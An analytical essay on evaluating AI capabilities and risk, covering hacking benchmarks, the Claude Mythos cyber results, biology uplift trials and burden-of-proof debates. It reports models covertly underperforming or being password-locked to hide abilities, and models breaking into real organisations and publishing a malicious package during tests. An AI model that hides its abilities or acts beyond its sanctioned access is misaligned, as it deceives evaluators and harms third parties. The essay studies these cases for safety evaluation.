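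On a harder group of tests, where the model had to crash a program, a more sensitive crash detector alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.16 to 0.32. Naptime raised the score only to 0.36 on one attempt, but to 0.76 with the best of 20 attempts. Glazunov and Brand then looked for flaws in this favourable result, which few people in these disputes do, and noticed that many of the programs had a second, much easier way to crash. Once they removed it, the 0.76 fell to 0.55.

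Meta's team reported the models' scores correctly but was wrong to treat them as a measure of what the models could do. Its practical forecast held up better, at least for a few months. Glazunov and Brand also thought that such tools needed "substantial progress" before they would matter to working researchers, since a test program always contains a flaw and much of a researcher's job is finding where to look. But Willison (2024) reports that by November 2024 Naptime's successor had found a previously unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, before the faulty code was released.

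### How much a low score can hide

On a single attempt with Meta's prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro both scored 0.01. With Naptime and 20 attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 0.21 and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 0.99. A reader could not have predicted from the original scores which model would improve more. Both models had the same tools, but smaller models had trouble combining several tools correctly in one attempt.

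Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to quantify such gains in general. For techniques applied to a finished model, they estimated how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement. If a model was trained with computation *C*, and would have needed *C′* to perform as well without the technique, the gain is *C′*/*C*. A gain of 5 means that the technique improves the model as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would.

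Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Asking a model to think step by step had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks. Minerva, whose result surprised Steinhardt's forecasters, combined carefully cleaned mathematical text with majority voting, for a gain above 2,000 on two maths benchmarks. Any further training usually cost less than 1% of the original training, so people who can't afford to build a leading model can still improve one.

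These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on the papers that introduced each technique, which tend to feature the tasks where it helped most. A calculator helps a model with sums but not translation, whereas more training usually helps with both. The researchers also did not know how well the gains from different techniques would add up.

METR (2024) found less room for improvement in its own measurements. On 195 tasks that required a model to act independently, such as repairing a server or building a simple website, OpenAI's further training had already raised GPT-4's score from 5% to 30%. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a trained checker that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose to 38%, but the gain was small enough that it could be due to chance. Two other people's popular scaffolds did worse than METR's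 simplest one with the same model, so extra software can also lower a score.

METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it well for this kind of work. That is compatible with Naptime's large gains, because Glazunov and Brand started from a test that didn't allow the model to reason, while METR started from a system that already worked. The size of the gain depends on how badly the first test was run, which the tester often can't tell.

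### Hiding an ability on purpose

Testers usually don't know everything a model can do, so they can't tell when their elicitation has found it all. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding abilities they knew the models had. They trained models to answer well if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they tried to recover the hidden abilities by training the models further without the password. Since they knew how well each model did with the password, they could measure how much of that performance the training recovered.

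Good demonstrations worked best. For programming and maths problems, a single well-solved example often restored most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Training on one subject often restored ability in others, even when each subject had its own password.

Poor demonstrations recovered less of the locked models' ability. After training on answers from Llama 7B, a weak model, the locked models did better than Llama but often stayed well below their own level with the password, and more examples did not help. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3's hacking and weapons-related abilities by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, which weakens the conclusions from those tests.

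They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations and rewards the model for its own correct answers. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems per round and then trained on 64 of its best answers. A locked model that still gets 20% of problems right will produce about 128 correct answers per round, more than the 64 it needs. A model that gets only one in a thousand right will produce no correct answers in about half the rounds, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Accordingly, the method recovered most of the programming ability but did much worse in maths, where the locked model, imitating a weak one, performed very badly. A model locked into producing random text did not recover.

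The method is therefore least reliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds what the available demonstrators can do and the model rarely shows it by accident. The dangerous abilities that testers would most like to rule out fit this description. Abilities that stay hidden for natural reasons may also be harder to recover than ones that researchers have recently locked. In a small-scale comparison, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. A model may also underperform covertly, as OpenAI (November 2026) reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*.

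### Scores that are still rising

METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task, but newer models can benefit from far more. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the testing company Irregular raised the token limits on their private hacking tests. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, so any test with a smaller budget was missing abilities that cost little to reveal.

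The token budget also affects forecasts. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models can complete tasks that take a human expert roughly 2 hours, with an 80% success rate. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rises to roughly 14 hours at the same success rate. The 14-hour figure is partly extrapolated, because the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours. The trend over the past year is also about 60% steeper with the larger budget, so someone who used only the smaller one would underestimate both what models can do and how fast they are improving.

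More computation does not help indefinitely. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, finds diminishing returns and an eventual plateau in every period it examined. AISI itself saw a plateau on a health benchmark, where a model gets little feedback on its work, but its *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports no plateau so far in simulated network attacks.

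Even there, each further gain takes more tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those two points. If every doubling adds the same amount, each adds about 5.4 percentage points, and the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

If a tester reports only "5%", readers can't tell whether the model could have scored higher. The report should also give the tools, the number of attempts, the token limit and the work that went into the prompts, and show the score at several budgets. If the score was still rising when the test stopped, it is a lower bound. If it was flat, more of the same effort would probably not help, though a different kind might. For example, GPT-4 Turbo would have levelled off at about 0.50 with Meta's prompt, but it solved every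 buffer overflow puzzle once it had tools.

Testers can't anticipate tools that nobody has built. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of a model with public weights, which might become much more capable after its release if someone builds a better scaffold. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers keep a safety buffer by adding protective measures before a model reaches the level that tests have identified as dangerous. The inability argument, that a model is safe because it can't do the harmful thing, needs a margin of this kind.

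### Claude Mythos and the sceptics

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers because of its hacking skills. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had produced working exploits, or ways of taking advantage of a flaw, 181 times in a test based on the web browser Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts at the same task. Unlike Naptime's gain, which came from testing old models better, this one came mainly from a new model. Only a month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, which was a fair description of that model but a poor guide to what Mythos Preview could do.

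The sceptical reading starts from the details of the Mythos test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). According to *Firefox 147*, a reader's summary of the card, Mythos fully succeeded in 181 of 250 trials (72.4%). The test imitated part of Firefox but left out the sandbox, a barrier that would normally contain an attack, and other defences. Nearly every success also relied on the same two flaws. According to a companion page, *Section 3*, the rate of full success was 4.4% when Anthropic removed those two flaws.

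Anyone who took 72.4% as the share of Firefox's flaws that Mythos could exploit was therefore badly wrong. Because the 181 successes were not independent, they provide little more evidence about other flaws than a few successes would. But Opus 4.6 could use the same two flaws and fully succeeded in only 0.8% of trials, so the sceptics' point does not remove the difference between the models. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, and choosing the best ones is part of the skill. Even without those two flaws, Mythos achieved at least partial success in 85.2% of trials, compared with 7.6% for Opus 4.6.

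Contamination was also possible, because Firefox's developers had already fixed the flaws in the test. Anthropic later tested its models on flaws that became public after their training data ended. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos could produce working exploits for such flaws in hours instead of weeks. Carlini and colleagues also describe flaws that Mythos could not have remembered because nobody had reported them, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

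Finding flaws is a separate skill from exploiting them, and the evidence of a leap in finding them is weaker. Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* notes that Mozilla's security notice for the relevant Firefox release lists 41 entries, only three of which individually credit Anthropic's team. A total of 271 without a breakdown by severity shows that Mythos can find many flaws, but not how many an attacker could use.

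Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. Across about fifteen benchmarks, most of which tested exploitation, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Claims that it was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were often based on an early version of Mythos or on tests where both models scored near the maximum.

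Epoch AI was more doubtful about Mythos's ability to find flaws. The number of serious flaws that 21 organisations recorded in May was 262% above its 2025 level, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search, so the increase may reflect spending more than skill. Epoch AI also cites the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked code library in which Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than earlier tools. This is weak evidence against Mythos, though, because other AI tools had already searched the code and may have left few flaws to find.

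AISI independently tested Mythos on complete attacks against simulated networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos finished a 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours for this attack, which no model had finished before. Mythos failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. AISI wrote that this did not necessarily show that Mythos was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck on the ordinary computers that came first.

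AISI's caution about the April failure was justified. In May, its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Concluding from the April failure that "Mythos can't attack industrial systems" would have been wrong within weeks about a model with the same name. AISI was equally careful about the successes. Its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target.

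### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during testing, several of its models had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic then searched its own records and found that three Claude models had compromised three real organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left a connection open.

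BTW Media reports that in four runs Claude Opus 4.7 reached one company's login details and working data, that an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets before it compromised an application, and that Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public website for Python software. Willison (2026) adds that 15 real systems ran the package in the hour before automated scanners had it taken down.

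These incidents are direct evidence that models can break into some real systems whose owners never agreed to be part of a test, which AISI's simulations couldn't provide. They are weaker evidence of advanced skill, because Anthropic says the models used basic weaknesses and no previously unknown flaws. Ross McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, thought the OpenAI case was more about containment than about attackers, and saw the same lessons in Anthropic's.

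The incidents also don't show how often models would succeed if they tried to attack real organisations. Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, but most of the models in those runs were not trying to do so. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were running without the usual safeguards against hacking, which matters to anyone estimating what customers could do with the released versions. It also mentions a separate incident at AISI, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

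The count of three was too low. Anthropic later explained that its automated search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Carlini and colleagues had described Opus 4.6 as almost unable to develop exploits by itself. Both findings can be true, because someone who finds a weak password doesn't need to develop an exploit. The near-zero score on exploit development was therefore poor evidence that the model could not get into a real system.

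### What ordinary users could achieve

Thorough elicitation can also make a model seem more reliable than it is. According to Epoch AI's list of hacking benchmarks, some scores are a model's average success rate across attempts, while one of OpenAI's benchmarks counts a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds 10% of the time on each independent attempt would score 10% by the first method and about 72% by the second (1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72). Someone who read the higher figure as the chance of success on a single attempt would overestimate it about sevenfold.

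The best of many attempts is a fair measure when the user can tell which attempt worked and the failed ones cost little and do little harm. A crash is easy to recognize, and at AISI's average of $10 a run, a 10% success rate means about $100 per success. But an attacker's failed attempts on a real network may alert its defenders, and a person who asks for twelve versions of a legal argument may not know which one is sound.

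The cost of a successful run can mislead in the same way. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because they could not have known which of about a thousand runs would succeed. Together the runs cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings, so a fairer estimate is a few hundred dollars per finding.

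Hints also raise scores. ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks on Epoch AI's list, gives the model a description of the flaw and switches off the standard defences. AISI's simulated attacks begin after the attacker has got into the network. These are sensible ways to study one part of an attack, but a criminal would have to carry out the other parts too.

Some evidence suggests that beginners could use a model to find and exploit serious flaws. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. This anecdote shows that such a result is possible but not how common it is, and engineers at an AI company are not ordinary users. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release should consider what a skilled, well-funded team could do with it. To learn what most people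 would achieve, researchers have to give the model to ordinary people and compare their results with those of people working without it.

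## Biology tests and the burden of proof in risk assessment

Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with an AI system and without it. Researchers have measured it several times in biology, because governments and AI companies worry that a chatbot could help someone with little training to make a biological weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so each study has used a safer substitute, such as a written plan, an exam or harmless laboratory tasks. People have then drawn conclusions about weapons from the results.

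### Two trials in early 2024

The research organisation RAND tested language models from the summer of 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes how 12 teams of three researchers played attackers and spent up to seven weeks writing a plan. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models. Experts in biology and security scored each plan's feasibility from 1 to 9.

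The teams with AI averaged 3.30 and the teams without it 3.52, and no plan was good enough to carry out. The p-value for the difference in scores was 0.64, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time.

Twelve teams are too few to show much. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with AI to about 0.8 points better. Who was on a team mattered more than which tools it had. Three extra teams with different backgrounds all had a model and worked on the same scenario, and their scores ranged from 1.25 to 5.24. The best of them was scored more leniently, and Mouton and colleagues attributed its success to careful reading of scientific papers.

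One of the two models also refused to answer many questions, so its users went back to Google. Its failure to help them was partly due to its safeguards and is weak evidence about its knowledge.

Mouton and colleagues nevertheless concluded that planning such an attack "lies beyond the existing capability frontier" of language models. They based this claim about what the models can do mainly on the lack of a significant difference between small groups, although they listed other possible explanations, including that the participants may not have known enough to imitate real attackers.

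OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial with GPT-4. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 people with at least one university course in biology answered written questions about five stages of making a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

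On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but this depended on a correction for making many comparisons. Researchers who run 50 tests at the usual 5% level can expect two or three false positives, so they require stronger evidence for each result. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons, for which the standard correction would lower the threshold from 5% to 0.1%. OpenAI says in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had looked only at total accuracy.

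Choosing that single measure after seeing the results would have been cherry-picking. But the correction reduces false alarms by making real effects easier to miss, and OpenAI pointed out that when testing for danger, a miss may be much worse than a false alarm. It also said that with 100 people it could detect only very large effects. OpenAI therefore overstated its findings a little when it wrote that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift", because a trial that can detect only large effects can't show that an effect is at most mild.

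### From "not significant" to "low risk"

Other people dropped most of these qualifications. A blog post titled *OpenAI* (2024) began its comments with "Good news!" and quoted a summary of the trial headed "GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low", which said that GPT-4 posed "negligible additional risk". The headline of The Independent's *ChatGPT creator building 'early warning system' for AI biological weapon* added that it "probably won't happen", although the article reported that the finding was not conclusive. RAND's own abstract obscures the uncertainty of its trial by stating that the models "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack". Readers will understand this correctly if they notice the word "measurably" and know how little the trial could measure.

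GPT-4 may well have posed little risk. The students and biologists tested could already find a lot of dangerous information online, and neither trial tested whether anyone could carry out a plan in a laboratory. The lack of statistical significance adds little to these reasons for thinking the risk was low. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that the limitations of both trials made them more useful for designing further research than as definitive findings.

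### A test on which models beat virologists

In 2025 the Virology Capabilities Test gave the opposite impression. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, many of which include images, about laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer language model. Leading models soon outscored the experts.

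This result was surprising because the knowledge tested is supposed to come from experience. The *Beam Model Technical Report* warns against concluding that a model that knows more than a virologist can help anyone do a virologist's work, including work on a weapon. It says that the test measures relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

The low human score also makes the comparison sound more impressive than it is. A model that scored 45% would more than double the experts' score but still get most of the questions wrong. A beginner might miss wrong answers that a virologist could catch. The questions also use technical language that a beginner wouldn't know how to write.

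Experts treated such results as a warning sign. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models reached certain levels of ability, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

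The specialists were estimating how much a high score would change the risk, and nobody has enough data on such epidemics to check their estimates. They may also have assumed that a model with that score would be good at other tasks, such as guiding a beginner through an experiment. Researchers could test that assumption separately.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices do biology tasks in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks, in 39 sessions of four hours each. The tasks modelled steps in producing a virus, without using a dangerous one. Researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from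 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

Hong and colleagues had declared in advance that the main outcome would be completing three core tasks, one of which was growing cells.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.76 |
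| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio in the first row runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might have cut the completion rate by about three-quarters, or it might have more than doubled it.

Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people did, the trial had little chance of detecting a smaller effect. If AI really doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, about ten people with AI would finish on average, compared with five without it. But if five people finished in the internet group, at least 13 would have to finish in the AI group for the difference to be significant at the 5% level under the researchers' statistical test. Allowing for chance in both groups, the trial would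 have detected a doubling about 29% of the time. Hong and colleagues calculated about 36% for an effect of similar size.

The trial would therefore probably have missed a doubling. The researchers would have needed more than 700 people for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from such a low starting rate.

The third row of the table is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests, because it leaves out people who attended less often and is one of several comparisons. Someone who expected AI to be dangerous could still cite it because it is statistically significant. How far people got is better evidence of some benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group did better on 21 of them. When they pooled the results for all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They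 chose this analysis after the trial, but it makes better use of the data than counting nine finishers.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. During the trial, the people with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Under-elicitation may explain some of the shortfall, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. The trial is therefore a fair test of what beginners did with AI after four hours of training, but not of what they could have done with better training.

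The models were also from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks of the study. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst that leading models could do, and developers had released much stronger models by December 2026.

### What the trial did to forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that most respondents greatly overestimated both the novices and the AI.

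| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

In the institute's earlier tournament, superforecasters underestimated how well AI would do on mathematics benchmarks. Here they overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory, although they came closer than the virologists. Forecasters who underestimate AI's test scores can therefore still overestimate how much it will help people in practice.

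After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change was sensible, because the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect and the question also covered accidental leaks from laboratories, which may have nothing to do with AI.

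The respondents also said in advance what result would raise their estimates. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate would rise to 0.7%. They expected only about 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat in 2026. Stating this beforehand makes it harder to explain away the next result, whether it is high or low.

### Showing a danger and ruling it out

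A well-documented case of a novice making a dangerous virus with a chatbot's guidance would show that this can happen, but not that the chatbot was necessary, since five people in Hong's trial finished the core tasks without one. A comparison group could show that AI makes success more likely.

To rule out a danger, researchers have to show that the chance of success is below some limit. If each novice has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that none of *n* novices succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For that chance to fall to 5%, *n* must be about 3/*p*. So to be 95% confident that fewer than one novice in a thousand would succeed, researchers would need to test about 3,000 novices and see every one fail. Even then, they would have tested only one set of models, tools and tasks.

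"There is no evidence that AI helps" and "there is no evidence that AI is safe" can both accurately describe the same small trial. Which statement people act on depends on who has the burden of proof.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic has tended to put the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, including programs that block dangerous requests about weapons. It had not established that the model would significantly help someone with basic training make such a weapon. It had ruled this out for earlier models but said it could no longer do so.

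Hong's participants used Claude Opus 4 that summer, and their results don't show that the decision was a mistake. A company that considers a missed danger much worse than a false alarm can reasonably add a safeguard on weak evidence. But reporting the decision as proof that Claude could help build a weapon would have been a mistake.

However, precautions have to work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentator's summary, reports that Anthropic worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its blocking programs. Anyone who had accepted that the models were safe because of those programs had been relying on protection that was partly missing.

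Anthropic now uses two thresholds, a lower one for weapons that already exist and a higher one for new weapons. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), it treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that the company's tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

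The two judgements require different evidence. Anthropic can treat a model as having reached the lower threshold without proving that it has, but its judgement that a model is below the higher threshold depends on how thoroughly the company looked.

The introduction to Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. Announcing the change three months before the November judgement is better than making it quietly afterwards, but readers still need to compare the old and new wording before assuming that "not crossed" means the same thing in both periods.

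### Arguments from inability

If a model can't do the harmful thing, its developer doesn't need to show that the safeguards work or that the model has good intentions. But the argument that a model is safe because it is incapable of harm holds only under demanding conditions.

1. The test must include something that an attacker would have to be able to do. If a model fails at a step that attackers can skip or pay someone else to carry out, the failure provides little reassurance. One of RAND's teams avoided some of the hardest biology by planning to outsource it.
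2. The testers must get at least as much out of the model as an attacker could. A model that refuses to answer, like one of RAND's, may be very helpful to someone who removes its safeguards.
3. The model must not be hiding its abilities. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but it lists among the limitations that they may have stronger ones than it believes.
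4. There must be a margin for better tools and methods that appear after the test.

In discussing claims that AI increases biological risk, Reuel, Casper and colleagues (2024) say in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that a confident answer requires both a sound account of how AI could lead to harm and a robust way to test that account. The same requirement applies to claims that AI can't increase the risk, because a test of one route to harm can't rule out harm by another.

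The tests must also be hard enough for the model to fail. This has become a problem in software, where the worry is that AI could automate AI research and speed it up dangerously. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model's results fitted the trend from earlier models. That estimate is reasonable, but a trend gives less protection against a sudden jump in ability than a test the model clearly fails.

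By November, METR was less sure how much safety margin was left. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both can be true because a warning threshold is meant to be reached before the danger.

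In October METR had reviewed another part of the same report, on the risk that a model itself might act against people's interests in a high-stakes setting. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

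Jurkovic and colleagues accepted the conclusion mostly for a reason that weakens with each more capable model. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one, so another report that found a low risk would not be very reassuring by itself. It would be misleading for Anthropic to quote their agreement as an endorsement, or for critics to quote the criticism as a verdict that the models were dangerous.

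### Who has to prove what

AI companies have often defended precaution by arguing that nobody should wait for a disaster. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected some successors of o3 to reach the high-risk level in its safety rules. In a post about preparing for AI's future abilities in biology, OpenAI wrote that it didn't think it was "acceptable to wait and see" whether an attack happened before deciding on safeguards. One attack could kill a very large number of people, and nobody could undo it.

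The obvious objection to "we can't rule it out" is that it is true of almost everything. Nobody has ruled out that YouTube helps would-be attackers, and Hong's participants found YouTube more useful than any AI model. RAND's best team relied on scientific papers. If being unable to rule out a danger were enough to justify restrictions, it would also justify restricting video websites and libraries.

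The objection shows that "we can't rule it out" is not a complete argument, but it doesn't refute precaution supported by estimates of the danger and of a safeguard's downsides. By specialists' median estimates, the yearly risk of an epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities. That increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year (0.012 × 100,000). Someone can weigh those deaths against a safeguard's expense and the legitimate research it blocks, or argue that the estimate is too high. These studies contain no similar estimate for YouTube, but one should be weighed and challenged in the same way.

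Some critics distrust the estimates themselves. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes two opponents of its position, the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write that estimating the probability of risk from artificial general intelligence "is not meaningful" because there is no past data to calibrate predictions. The investor Martin Casado argues that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the risk from existing computer systems. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

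The virologists' poor forecasts of the results of Hong's trial support some of this scepticism. Casado is also right to ask about marginal risk, and all three trials tested for it by giving one group only the internet. But he would leave the existing rules in place until someone has answered his question, which could take a long time. A trial with 153 people couldn't reliably detect a doubling, and the models it tested were out of date by the time the results appeared.

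Casper and colleagues argue that demanding a lot of evidence before regulating can prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies choose what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure, and the industry funds much of the research. Unprecedented disasters also leave no record until they happen. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it was destroyed in 1986. A shuttle that fails on one flight in five would still have about a 13% chance of completing nine flights (0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13), so nine successful flights could not establish that Challenger was safe.

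They also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation. The comparison is a good reason to check who is asking for more evidence, and they point out that five of the seventeen people who wrote one prominent call for evidence-based AI policy did not list their ties to companies. It is a weaker reason to reject the request, because the danger turned out to be real in all of their historical cases, which are tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. A fair count would also include feared dangers that never appeared, where people who asked for more evidence were right.

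Their practical proposal avoids much of this dispute. They distinguish rules that limit what developers may do with their systems from rules about how developers do it, such as registering a model, reporting accidents or letting outsiders assess the risks. They accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone limits on what developers may do, but they think it is a reason to adopt rules that produce information sooner. They call the cost of registration "practically negligible", which someone should check, especially for small companies. But a reporting requirement is easier to justify on weak evidence than a ban, because it does less harm if the danger turns out not to exist.

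The two camps are closer than the quotations suggest. Casper wrote *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* with Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani. Bommasani had led the call for evidence-based policy that Casper and colleagues criticise. He and his co-authors had asked for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy", so less committal measures could still be justified by weaker evidence.

Anthropic's reviews show why those measures might be worth having. Outsiders learned about the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's safeguards because the company disclosed it. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or stop its publication, though it did neither.
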